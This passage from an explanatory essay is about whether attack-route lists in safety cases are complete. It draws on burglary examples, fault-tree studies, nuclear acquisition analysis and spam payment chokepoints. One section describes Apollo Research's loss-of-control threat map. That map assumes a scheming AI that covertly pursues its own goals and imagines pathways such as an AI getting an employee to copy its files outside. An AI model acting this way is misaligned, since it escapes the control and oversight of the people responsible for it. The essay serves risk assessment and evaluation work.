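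The examples use the building's three routes as R. Using the keys with the camera left on is not a real route because the camera would detect the thief. The first tree therefore contains one route that works and one that doesn't, and it leaves out the other two that work.

A claim that a step is necessary requires Over-Match, meaning that L contains every real path. A step shared by everything in L is then shared by every real path. Under-Match, meaning that every path in L really works, can only show that a step is not necessary, which it does when one of those paths avoids the step. The analyst who overlooked the window called a step necessary, but her tree had only Under-Match.

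False routes in a tree with Over-Match can hide a real bottleneck, but a missing route is more dangerous. Audinot and colleagues likewise recommend Over-Match for defenders designing countermeasures. They think that experts usually build trees from example scenarios, so these trees have only Meet, and that a tree made by hand will rarely have Match.

They add a second window, in the roof of Room 2, to show how a tree can lose Over-Match. Both branches of their modified tree assume the roof window is shut. If it is open, the thief can get in through the roof undetected, but his path fits neither branch. The tree still has Under-Match, since every path it describes works.

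Their trees list situations, such as "Door 1 unlocked, Door 2 still locked", whereas many attack trees list actions, such as "use key 2". An insider who unlocked Door 1 and then Door 2 would fit their door branch without any changes, as would a skilled lock-picker, because the branch doesn't specify who unlocks the doors or how. An insider who unlocked Door 2 first would not fit, because the branch requires the doors to be unlocked in order. An analyst who describes steps by their results can therefore cover some methods she hasn't thought of, provided she doesn't add unnecessary conditions.

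A computer can check all four properties quickly for an OR or a sequential AND. An ordinary AND is harder, and even deciding whether it has Meet is NP-complete. Audinot and colleagues were also developing ATSyRA, a tool to help experts generate trees from system models. They found the task too complex and large to automate fully, so people still had to do some of the splitting into sub-goals. At the time, the tool covered only the physical layer of a system, such as rooms and the connections between them, and its developers were still working on the digital layer.

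As with the nuclear networks, the result is only as complete as the model. If nobody adds the roof window to the model, a tree can have Match and the thief can still come in through the roof.

### The box marked "all other problems"

An analyst who suspects her list is incomplete may add a branch called "other" and estimate how much belongs in it. A well-known psychology experiment suggests her estimate will be too low.

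In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how the structure of a fault tree for "a car fails to start" affected people's judgments. A fault tree resembles an attack tree but shows how a system can fail, usually without an attacker. The researchers asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car would not start, and to estimate how many delays each category of problem caused. They described the study again in a 1980 paper.

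One group saw the full tree, which had six named categories (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "All Other Problems". The two other groups each saw a pruned tree with only three of the named categories and "All Other Problems". One pruned tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, and the other left out the battery, fuel system and other engine problems. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

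People who saw the full tree put 7.8 percent of failures under "other". For people whose tree omitted the starting system, ignition and mischief, that figure should have risen to 46.8 percent, because "other" now had to include those three categories. It rose only to roughly 16 percent. Of the roughly 39 percentage points that should have moved to "other", only about 8 did, and the remaining 31 or so went to the three categories still shown on the tree.

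In a second study, people who saw pruned trees also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. Similarly, readers of a safety case that shows fewer routes may conclude both that the listed routes are the important ones and that the harm itself is less likely.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues report that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. This is worrying for expert review, because the mechanics must have known that ignition systems fail.

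The experiment compared people's estimates with those of others who saw the full tree, not with how often cars actually fail to start for each reason. The results therefore show that people's answers depend on which branches they see, but not which group was closer to the truth. Participants were also dividing up percentages, which is a different task from listing routes.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for the effect. The first is availability: people judge by what comes to mind, and causes missing from the page don't come to mind. The second is ambiguity, since someone who sees no ignition branch might count some ignition problems under the battery. The third is credibility: people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To separate these explanations, they varied the credibility of the tree's cover story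 and separately observed people coming up with causes themselves.

Each explanation suggests a different precaution for someone reviewing a threat model. If availability is the problem, she should write down her own routes before she looks at the developer's list or estimates what is missing. To reduce ambiguity, she can ask for exact definitions of the branches. If she worries that she trusts the authors too much, she can have a colleague secretly remove some branches from a copy of the tree and see whether other reviewers notice.

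She should also be wary of experts' stated confidence. When people give a range that they believe has a 98 percent chance of containing some unknown quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2 percent of the time. In the experiments that Slovic and colleagues review, it fell outside 20 to 50 percent of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment's clay foundation would fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing that height, and none of the seven ranges did.

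### Estimating how many routes are missing

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the lake's fish caught the first time. Analysts can use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of attack routes if two teams list routes separately.

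Suppose Team A lists 12 routes and Team B lists 10, with 8 routes on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different routes. Team B found 8 of Team A's 12 routes, or two-thirds of them. If it also found two-thirds of all the routes that exist, then its 10 routes are two-thirds of the total, and the total is 15:

N = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

So the estimate is that the teams have missed about one route.

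This figure depends on which routes the teams count as the same. If they decide that one of the 8 shared routes is really two different routes, one on each list, the overlap falls to 7, the number of routes found rises to 15, and the estimate rises to about 17. The teams should therefore agree on rules for matching routes before they compare their lists.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the teams' discoveries are independent, meaning that Team B is no more likely to find a route that Team A found than one that Team A missed. In practice, some routes are obvious and others obscure to everyone.

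Imagine that there are really 24 routes. Twelve are obvious, and each team has an 80 percent chance of finding any one of them. The other twelve are obscure, and each team has only a 10 percent chance of finding any one of those. On average, the results will be:

- **Routes each team finds:** 12 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.1 = 10.8
- **Routes both teams find:** 12 × 0.8² + 12 × 0.1² = 7.8
- **Different routes found in total:** 10.8 + 10.8 − 7.8 = 13.8
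- **Estimated number of routes:** 10.8² / 7.8 ≈ 15

These results are almost the same as in the first example, where the teams seemed to have missed about one route, but here they have missed ten.

More generally, let a and b be the average chances that Team A and Team B will find a route. Let c be the covariance of those chances across routes, which is positive when the routes that are easy for one team also tend to be easy for the other. If N is the true number of routes, the estimate will be roughly

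N × ab / (ab + c)

When c is positive, the estimate is too low. In the example, a and b are both 0.45 and c is 0.1225, so the estimate is about 62 percent of the true number. If neither team could ever think of a certain kind of route, such routes don't affect any of the counts, and the estimate is the same however many of them exist.

The estimate can also be too high. If Team A studies mainly doors and Team B studies mainly windows, their lists will overlap little, and the formula will give a huge number of missing routes. Both teams should therefore search the whole building, but they should have different backgrounds and no access to each other's notes. If the estimate is still far above the number of routes found, the list is probably incomplete. An estimate close to the number found is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the estimate would also be close if both teams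 tended to miss the same routes.

Even a correct estimate of how many routes are missing would not settle whether a step is necessary. Suppose all 14 known routes require the thief to switch off the camera, and exactly one route is missing. If both teams started out thinking that the camera was the main obstacle, the known routes are weak evidence that the missing one also involves it, because both teams would be likely to miss a route that avoids the camera.

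### Lists of routes to AI harms

AI agents under test in 2026 took routes that their testers had not listed. Researchers are now trying to make their lists more systematic. In June 2026, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published one attempt, *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development*. The map covers pathways by which people could lose control of AI systems after a developer automates its own research and development with AI.

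The map applies to a highly capable AI system that its developer uses for AI research and development. Apollo does not assume that the system can carry out every action perfectly or without detection. The system is also misaligned and prone to scheming, which means that it covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share.

Apollo Research's map includes only pathways that the AI system carries out without human involvement. It would therefore leave out a pathway in which the system persuades an employee to copy its files to an outside server. If every pathway on the map required a certain step, this would show at most that the step is necessary for a system acting alone.

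Apollo compiled the map from published threat scenarios and its own expertise, and it asks readers to send in missing mechanisms. But readers who know the same scenarios will tend to have the same blind spots. If a second team built its own map from those scenarios, the two maps would overlap a lot, and a capture-recapture estimate of what they missed would probably be too low. A reviewer who drew up her own pathways before looking at Apollo's would provide a better comparison.

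The workshop paper also describes a method, developed by Wisakanto and colleagues, that relies less on existing scenarios. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of different fields, its affordances (roughly, what it has the means and opportunity to do), and the areas of life it could affect. They trace pathways forward from the system's features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. An assessor working in both directions may notice pathways she would miss by working in only one, but people still supply the categories and the answers.

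Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because the scenarios analysts choose may cover only a fraction of the possibilities. There are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has established taxonomies, and is harder still to achieve for loss of control, which has no historical cases to learn from. Most risk models also describe a single likely attack against a fixed defence, whereas real attackers change tactics when defenders respond.

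Workshop participants expected the field to need several risk models rather than one. The paper suggests that people can be more confident in an estimate when models with different assumptions agree, and that disagreement can show which assumptions matter most. Disagreement is probably more useful for lists of routes. If every route on one team's list includes a certain step and another team has found a route without it, the teams can check whether that route works. If every route on both lists includes the step, it may be necessary, or both teams may have relied on the same scenarios.

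Jackson and colleagues say that a lower bound can still help people compare countermeasures or identify the main pathways. It is less suitable for safety assurance, which calls for an upper bound or a worst case. An inability argument is meant to provide that assurance, so it needs more support than a list of the main pathways.

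## Pruning routes without creating a false bottleneck

A good search produces more routes than anyone has time to study, so the analyst removes some. She may remove a route because it is redundant, meaning that it contains every step of another listed route plus some extra ones. This never changes which steps are necessary. She may also remove a route that seems implausible because she doubts a real adversary could or would take it. This can change which steps are necessary, because the remaining routes may all share a step that the removed route avoided.

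### Redundant routes and implausible routes

Suppose the list for the building includes a route in which a thief has an insider open both doors, steals key 2, and switches the camera off. The analyst can safely drop this route, which is the insider route with an extra key, because it includes every step that the shorter routes share.

If she instead drops the window route because the window is usually shut, both remaining routes include "camera off", so that step becomes necessary in her analysis even though the building hasn't changed. The safety case should list her belief about the window as an assumption. Otherwise a reader will take the camera's importance for a fact about the building.

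The analyst should also remove implausible routes before redundant ones. Suppose the owner has bricked up the window, and the analyst has shortened her list to two routes: both keys with the camera off, and the insider with the camera off. She then learns that the insider can open only Door 1, so she crosses off the insider route. Key 1 now looks necessary because the only route left uses it. But a thief with key 2 and an insider at Door 1 can still get in. She had dropped that combination as redundant when the insider alone seemed to be enough, and it stopped being redundant when the shorter route failed. Correcting the tree and expanding it again would also restore the missing combination.

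Among the routes an analyst has removed, only those that avoid step X threaten her claim that X is necessary. Putting back a route that includes X would leave X necessary, so she doesn't have to defend every removal equally. If she has removed 40 routes and 37 of them involve switching off the camera, her claim that the camera must be switched off depends on her reasons for removing the other three.

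### Why not keep everything?

A thief could tunnel in from the cellar next door, or spend ten years becoming the owner's trusted business partner. An analyst who kept every route she could imagine would never finish. She would also find almost no necessary steps, because she could always imagine a way around them. A list that gives equal weight to a helicopter landing and an unlocked door doesn't help the owner decide whether to spend his money on the camera or the window.

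This is a good argument for pruning, but it applies mostly to testing a model on a route or guarding against that route, which take a lot of work. Keeping a route in the tree takes almost none, since one pass through the tree is enough to check whether a step is necessary. An analyst can therefore leave the window out of this year's test plan and still include it when she computes the shared steps. She needs to remove a route from the tree only when it would hide a bottleneck that she has good reason to believe is real.

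### The five-year rule

Nuclear inspectors prune routes by how long they would take. The IAEA counts an acquisition path as technically plausible if the state could "acquire at least one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years". A significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis* (Renda, Kim and colleagues, European Commission Joint Research Centre) describes this as a screen that excludes options too distant to justify further analysis. The agency's plan for a state has to cover every path that passes the screen, so without some limit the inspectors' work would be endless.

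The rule's strengths are that it specifies an outcome and a deadline, and that it is based on what a state could do, not what its government seems to want. It also separates feasibility from plausibility. A path is feasible if the technology exists, regardless of the state, and plausible if the state in question could complete it in time.

The time estimate is the weak point, because analysts have to compare the difficulty of each step with the state's abilities, and experts disagree about the difficulty. Renda and colleagues quote one study that says all enrichment techniques require sophisticated technology in large and expensive facilities. Another concludes that a country with little industry and no experience could enrich uranium for weapons in a small centrifuge plant.

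The time also depends on how hard a state tries. During the Second World War, the United States took a project that would have needed nearly two decades in peacetime and finished it in less than half that time, by working faster and carrying out steps in parallel. When researchers applied project-management methods to known nuclear programmes, the predicted times tended to be wrong, because motives and institutional obstacles often mattered more than engineering.

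Estimates are most uncertain for secret plants because the state can choose its own process, site and suppliers, whereas diversion takes material from an existing, declared plant whose design inspectors know. *Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, likewise finds it much harder to quantify a state's ability to set up and hide an undeclared facility. Secret plants also tend to take longer than diversion, so a time limit is most likely to exclude the paths with the least certain estimates.

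Errors in time estimates can be as large as the time limit itself. Renda and colleagues cite an academic study of US intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programmes, which suggests that analysts have underestimated states' capabilities by around five years. A capability they judge to be five years away may therefore already exist. With errors that large, an analyst who wants to keep every path a state could complete within five years has to keep every path estimated to take up to ten.

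Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the proposed methods and the historical evidence, and concluded that estimates of completion time can be very uncertain and open to bias, which could make safeguards less effective. Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) had already called for a sounder basis for technical plausibility and for analysts to assess the uncertainty in the information they collect.

The order of the agency's procedure adds to the difficulty. *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) lists four steps: staff gather information about the state, identify the technically plausible paths, assess the steps along those paths, and estimate how long each path would take. Plausibility depends on time, so staff have to use a preliminary time estimate in the second step, and a path they wrongly exclude there never gets the fuller estimate made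 in the fourth.

Evaluators of AI models also have to account for the model's help when they prune routes by time or skill. Suppose an evaluator removes a route because a novice would need two years to learn it. That estimate is probably for a novice without the model, and the model might cut the time to two months. To find out, she has to test the model on the route she hoped to leave out.

### A route that experts had dismissed

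In 1991, after the Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). In this method, a strong magnetic field separates the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238 in a beam of uranium ions. The United States had used EMIS in the Manhattan Project, with machines called calutrons, and abandoned it once another method, gaseous diffusion, was working.

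In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, write that national intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all failed to consider EMIS, which they call a major intelligence error. Some experts found the programme hard to believe even after inspectors had begun to uncover it. The three groups had access to different information and still made the same mistake, so their agreement before the war was weak evidence that the route was closed.

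Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, objects to calling electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) an "obsolete process" because, he says, 46 years of progress in computers and particle accelerators could transform it for a user who did not care much about cost. The United States dropped EMIS because it had found a better method. EMIS still worked, although it was a poor choice for a country that could use either method and wanted to save money.

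Iraq also had reasons to choose EMIS. Electricity was cheap and abundant, with much of the country's hydroelectric capacity idle. The components were uncontrolled items available to any research laboratory, although Iraq needed them in unusual numbers. It ordered the large iron magnet cores from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. It also considered gaseous diffusion but rejected it, partly because buying the supplies might attract attention. EMIS was attractive partly because experts had neglected it. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the nuclear powers had been concentrating on the most advanced technologies while Iraq returned to the first process that ever worked, which was also the best described in the scientific literature.

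Davis and Kay don't know whether the programme would have succeeded. The main plant, at Tarmiya, had room for 70 separators, and eight were running when the war began. At full capacity it could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Iraq declared that it had produced about 600 grams of uranium with an average enrichment of 4 percent, whereas the planned product was above 90 percent. The case shows that analysts should have kept the route on their lists, even though nobody had shown that it would work for Iraq.

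Iraq began to explore EMIS in 1982, and the article estimates that in 1991 it was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. If that is right, the whole effort would have taken ten or eleven years. An analyst who pruned routes using a five-year limit could correctly have excluded EMIS in 1982, but by about 1988 excluding it would have been wrong.

Safeguards changed a great deal afterwards. Before 1991, inspectors in practice checked only the nuclear material that states declared, one facility at a time. They visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year but inspected little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq built several generations of EMIS equipment there during those years. The agency had the authority to request special inspections but had never used it.

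According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency then began to consider a state's nuclear activities as a whole, and in 1993 it started a programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary agreement under which states give inspectors more information and access. Acquisition path analysis is now part of this wider approach.

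Thorne's own lesson is to "keep an open mind and not discount any possibility". Taken literally, that would rule out all pruning, including the five-year limit. A more practical version would be to discount a possibility only with a written reason, so that someone can later check whether the reason still holds.

### Testing the easiest route first

An evaluator can also save work by testing the easiest routes and assuming that a model that fails them will fail the harder ones. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses this reasoning in a sample argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument divides cyberattacks into conventional ones and novel ones, which don't resemble any known attack.

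For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one example, the AI model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests at least the "easiest" risk models, those requiring the least sophisticated capabilities. If the AI model can't help with these, Goemans and colleagues think another area of high concern is unlikely.

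A model that can't complete the easier route is certain to fail the harder one only if the harder route contains every step of the easier one. In that case, the evaluator has only left out a redundant route. Otherwise, she is assuming that ability lies on a single scale, so that anyone who can do difficult things can also do simple ones.

A thief with a bad knee may be very good at making friends with employees but unable to climb through the building's window, which looks like the easiest route because it takes only one step. We can't tell from his failure at the window whether he could recruit an insider.

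People's skills are loosely ordered by difficulty, since someone who can write an operating system can usually write an email. Machines need not follow the same order. A pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers but can't read a sentence. A language model might fail at the attack route that is easiest for people, such as talking a help desk into resetting a password, which takes little technical knowledge, but succeed at a harder one, such as finding flaws in a large body of source code, which few people can do. An evaluator can check for this by adding a few harder tasks that require different skills. If the model passes one of them after failing an easier task, she can no longer rely on the human order of difficulty for that model.

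Which route is easiest also depends on what the attacker already has. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) examines how ten states chose between uranium and plutonium. South Africa enriched uranium by an aerodynamic process that was not very efficient and required a huge industrial base and a dangerous carrier gas. It had developed the process because enriched uranium would sell for more than ore concentrate, and it later used the technology to build crude weapons. An analyst who ranked the methods by general ease would have put this one well down the list.

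Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks on which the model does badly. The same pressure could affect which routes evaluators call easiest. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to justify their choice of risk models, for instance with work by authoritative third parties. They also note that some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, and suggest that developers work with government agencies that may know about them.

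Conventional and novel attacks cover every possible attack, but only because "novel" means everything that isn't conventional. The novel category resembles the "All Other Problems" branch in the car experiment. Nobody can test a model on the attacks in it, so the template relies on monitoring instead. The developer has to show that it watches for new kinds of attack, would revise the safety case if one appeared, and could take the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might come faster than anyone could respond, that monitoring may not catch misuse of an open-source model in time, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

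Monitoring is a sensible response to attack routes that nobody can list, but it doesn't support an inability argument. It only means that someone may notice a new attack in time to limit the damage. A developer who relies on monitoring for novel attacks can claim at most that a step is necessary for conventional attacks.

### Routes that adversaries have seldom used

Analysts often drop routes that have rarely or never occurred. In the early 1980s, this rule would have removed electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). According to Grape and colleagues, states preferred EMIS and gaseous diffusion in the 1940s and gas centrifuges later. Expectations in 1991 followed the same pattern, and the first inspection team in Iraq aimed, among other things, to trace a suspected centrifuge programme. Iraq did have one, but Davis and Kay call EMIS the linchpin of its nuclear effort.

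Past frequencies predict accidents better than attacks because attackers respond to defenses. Replacing a car's starter motor doesn't make its battery fail more often, but a thief may well turn to the window because the owner has bought a better camera. The record shows what adversaries chose when they faced the obstacles of the time, so an analyst who treats those choices as random will miss how they shift when the obstacles change.

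Iraq seems to have made such a switch after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981. Reactors can produce plutonium, so the attack damaged one possible route to a bomb. The Iraqis told inspectors that it had led them to begin a secret enrichment programme, which was harder to detect. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who appears to have led the nuclear effort, said the government chose enrichment over reactors because it would also give the country useful industry and trained staff. It suited Iraq to blame the bombing, and Davis and Kay say that Iraq's real intentions at Osirak remain unknown.

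Switching is also common among the ten states that Grape and colleagues studied. They classify four, including Pakistan, as having refocused on a different route from the one each state first explored. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Canada said it would stop cooperating on a Pakistani reactor unless Pakistan accepted full safeguards. Pakistan refused and set out to become self-sufficient in producing nuclear weapons.

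But closing a route doesn't always make a state switch to another, and states also switch for other reasons. Some switched because the enrichment work of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, opened a new route. Grape and colleagues found that relations between governments and the influence of proliferation networks mattered far more than uranium resources. The effect of export controls and safeguards depended heavily on the case. An analyst therefore can't assume that a blocked adversary will move to the next route on her list, or that it will give up.

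Pruning unlikely routes can make a precursor look necessary when it isn't. Suppose thieves have used the window, which avoids the camera, in only one burglary out of fifty, so the analyst removes that route. She reports that every thief needs to disable the camera, and the owner spends his whole budget on protecting it. The window is now the best way in, so she can no longer use the one-in-fifty figure to predict how often thieves will use it. To prune by likelihood, she has to estimate what thieves will do after the owner acts on her advice.

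Past frequencies are still useful for deciding which routes to test first. Common attacks will often remain common for a while, and a model that helps with them can do harm immediately.

### Keeping a pruning record

Goemans and colleagues attach a "side-claim" to each place where their argument depends on an assumption, such as the assumption that a list of risk models is complete. The developer then supports the side-claim with evidence or openly labels it as unsupported, and lists any defeaters. A removed route fits this format well. Its side-claim says that the stated actor can't or won't take the route, and the record explains why anyone should believe that. For the window, the record might look like this:

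| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Route removed | Climb in through the window |
| Type of pruning | Implausible, not redundant |
| Actor and resources | A thief with no business in the building and no tools beyond keys |
| Evidence | A guard found the window shut and barred on 1 March |
| Steps that become necessary | Camera off |
| What would bring the route back | Someone removes the bars, or thieves in the area start to carry cutting tools |
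| Decided by | The security manager, with a review by someone outside his department |
| Expires | 1 September |

If the analyst prunes by time or cost, the evidence should include her estimate, its likely range and the limit she used. With a limit of five years, an estimate of six is a much weaker reason to prune a route than an estimate of thirty. The expiry date guards against cases like Iraq's, where a reasonable exclusion becomes a mistake a few years later without anyone making a new decision. When a new AI model is released, the analyst should probably reopen every entry that relies on an estimate of skill or time.

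The record also lets a reviewer consider the removed routes together. If an analyst removes 40 routes that avoid the camera, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 percent. Goemans and colleagues similarly note that their own template presumes that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one.

To fill in the row on necessary steps, the analyst should start from the final, pruned list and put back each removed route on its own. Starting from the full list and removing routes one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose Room 2 has one window in the wall and another in the roof. If she removes only one window, the thief can still use the other, so no step becomes necessary and the removal looks harmless. If she removes both, "camera off" becomes necessary. Putting either window back on the pruned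 list makes "camera off" unnecessary again, so the entries for both windows should name it.

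## Grounds for calling a step unavoidable

Suppose an analyst has searched for attack routes, recorded why she pruned some, and found that all the rest share a step. She can say that every route she knows of includes that step. To say that every possible route includes it, she needs a reason that also covers routes nobody has thought of. People usually give one of five reasons, which the table lists from strongest to weakest.

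| Ground | What supports it | What would refute it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Well-tested science | Another physical process with the same result | Indefinitely, if the definition of the harm stays the same |
| Logic or definition | The meaning of the words in the claim | A case of the same harm that the definition leaves out | As long as the definition fits the harm people worry about |
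| Measured scarcity of substitutes | Data on what adversaries use and what switching costs them | One affordable substitute | Months or years, and less once defenders act on it |
| Dependence between skills | Evidence that nobody has the later skill without the earlier one | One person or model with only the later skill | Until people or machines can learn the skill in a new way |
| Expert agreement | Separate judgments from people with different backgrounds | One workable route that the experts missed | Unpredictable |

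Many claims rest on several of these grounds. A claim that needs all of its grounds to hold is no stronger than the weakest of them.

### Physical law and fissile material

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium, to sustain the chain reaction. Grape and colleagues, whose study of ten states came up in the discussion of pruning, call producing this material the hardest part of developing a nuclear weapon. By one estimate they cite, it took about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget.

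The ten states pursued fissile material in different ways. According to Grape and colleagues, the United States and the Soviet Union pursued uranium and plutonium in parallel. South Africa began with uranium alone, while Sweden, Israel and India began with plutonium alone. Pakistan, North Korea, Iraq and Iran changed direction. This variety doesn't weaken the claim that a bomb needs fissile material, because the claim is about what the methods produce. The experts who overlooked Iraq's enrichment method were still right that Iraq needed fissile material.

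Claims about particular production steps are much weaker. By 2015 Iran had a heavy-water plant and a nearly finished reactor, two of the three things it needed for plutonium. It had no plant to separate the plutonium from used fuel, and apparently no design for one. A separation plant was necessary for a plutonium bomb, but an inspector who thought it was necessary for any bomb would have been falsely reassured by its absence, because Iran had put most of its effort into enriching uranium.

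A state can also skip production by obtaining fissile material that already exists. In 1990 Iraq's leaders ordered their nuclear programme to divert highly enriched research fuel that was under international safeguards. Grape and colleagues also report unproven allegations that Israel obtained highly enriched uranium from the United States in the 1960s. A buyer or thief needs no enrichment plant or reactor, so obtaining fissile material is a necessary step but producing it is not. An AI model's inability to help anyone produce the material is therefore little evidence about the risk from someone who plans to steal it.

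Refuting the general claim would require a different physical process, such as a fusion bomb that needs no fission to set it off. Nobody is known to have built one. An analyst is more likely to err by switching to a different harm without noticing. A conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material needs no fissile material, so the claim doesn't apply if the analyst's real concern is contamination.

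### Logic, definition and the price of generality

An intruder must gain access to a computer system before copying files from it. This is true almost by definition, and new hacking techniques wouldn't make it false, because any new technique would count as another way of gaining access.

Even so, whether a step is necessary depends on how the harm is defined. Gaining access is necessary if the harm is "an outsider enters the system and copies files", but not if it is "the files become public". An employee can leak files he already has access to, and a clerk can leak a file by emailing it to the wrong address.

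The bigger difficulty is that an evaluator can't easily test whether a model is able to "gain access". In the building example, she could describe the thief's task at four levels of generality:

| Step | Does every route include it? | What she would have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Steal key 1 | No, an insider or the window will do | Stealing one key |
| Get through Door 1 | No, the window will do | Every way through one door |
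| Get into Room 2 | Yes, while the safe stays there | Every way through any door, window, wall or roof |
| Reach the safe somehow | Yes, by definition | Everything |

As the step becomes more general, she can be surer that it is necessary, but she has less idea what to measure.

An inability argument has two premises. Let C be the set of actions that count as doing the step. The first premise is that every route includes at least one action in C, and the second is that the model can't do any action in C. Adding actions to C can make the first premise true but never false, and it can make the second premise false but never true. If C includes every possible action, the first premise is trivially true, and the second means that the model can't do anything.

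Suppose the evaluator is 95 percent confident that the model can't do any given action in C, and for simplicity that these judgments are independent. If C contains one action, she is 95 percent confident in the second premise. With six actions her confidence falls to 0.95^6, or about 74 percent, and with twenty to about 36 percent. The real decline is probably slower, because a model that fails at one action is more likely to fail at similar ones. But the calculation also assumes that she can list the actions in C, which she can't do for "gain access".

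The best necessary steps are general but still involve something specific that people can check. Obtaining fissile material for a nuclear weapon is one example, since there are many ways to make the material but inspectors can weigh and count the result. Few other harms depend so completely on one substance. For harms that don't, an analyst may look for a service or resource that adversaries would find hard to replace.

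### Scarce substitutes in the spam trade

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for such a resource in email spam by tracing the business from the email to the delivered product. A spammer usually works on commission for an affiliate program, which runs online shops, takes the payments and arranges for suppliers to ship the goods. The shops also need domain names, which they get from companies called registrars, and computers to host their websites.

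The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Some came from outside partners, including anti-spam companies, and others from captive copies of the software that criminals use to send spam. An automated browser visited the sites and saved the pages. The researchers then grouped similar pages and identified 45 affiliate programs and shop brands that sold medicines, replica luxury goods or pirated software. They also recorded which companies had registered the domain names and hosted the sites.

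To find out which banks handled the money, the researchers attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorized. The company that issued their payment cards gave them the transaction records, which identified the sellers' banks. Just over a dozen banks appeared in the records, and only three of them served the programs behind more than 95 percent of the spam for these goods. The researchers hadn't bought from every site, so this figure assumes that all the shops in a program used the same bank. Their purchases fitted that assumption with two exceptions.

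A step can be concentrated in a few providers and still be easy to avoid. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the spam-advertised domains. But there were about 900 accredited registrars for the main types of domain, and spammers could buy many names in bulk for less than a dollar each. Hosting was even easier to replace. Banks were harder to replace because few would knowingly accept such risky customers. Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find a payment provider that would open an account in less than five days, and providers withheld part of a seller's income to cover later refunds.

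The purchases continued for another four months. Many programs had changed banks, but nearly all had moved to banks already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. This is better evidence of scarcity than the first three months of data, because it shows where sellers went when they moved. It still doesn't show where they would go if somebody deliberately closed their accounts.

Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and brand owners began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks about particular sellers' accounts. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 programs for about two years and completed 429 purchases, which passed through 30 banks. They looked at what happened after a program stopped using an account, and whether a brand owner had complained about that account. The percentages below combine some of their categories.

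| Next purchase from the same program | Software, no complaint (44 accounts) | Software, complaint (16) | Medicines, no complaint (141) | Medicines, complaint (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Went through a different bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Complaints drove medicine sellers to other banks but, on this measure, didn't put more of them out of business. Software sellers did much worse. A large software company had targeted every program it could find with complaints, and then each new account those programs opened. Two programs kept their accounts by removing that company's products and selling other companies' software instead, so one participant in an underground forum was exaggerating when they wrote that all the software programs had closed.

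The software result rests on only 16 accounts. Some sellers had also learned to spot undercover buyers, so a refused order doesn't always mean the seller couldn't take payments. But messages that programs sent to their own spammers support the main finding. One program told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another.

Sellers found several ways around the pressure. When the study began, close to 90 percent of medicine sales carried the correct business code, but in the last two months nearly 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Some medicine sellers tried cash on delivery, money transfers or electronic cheques. Software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, reportedly without success.

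These substitutes had costs. When one program began asking new customers for photo identification to keep out investigators, one of its spammers complained that only about 10 percent of his orders went through. A program that lost its bank could also lose the money the bank was holding, in many cases more than a million dollars.

The two studies let us judge three claims about what spammers need:

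- "They must use one of these three banks" was false within two years.
- "They must take card payments through some bank" came close to the truth for anyone selling to Western consumers on a large scale. In an earlier study that McCoy and colleagues cite, cards brought in more than 95 percent of a large online pharmacy's revenue.
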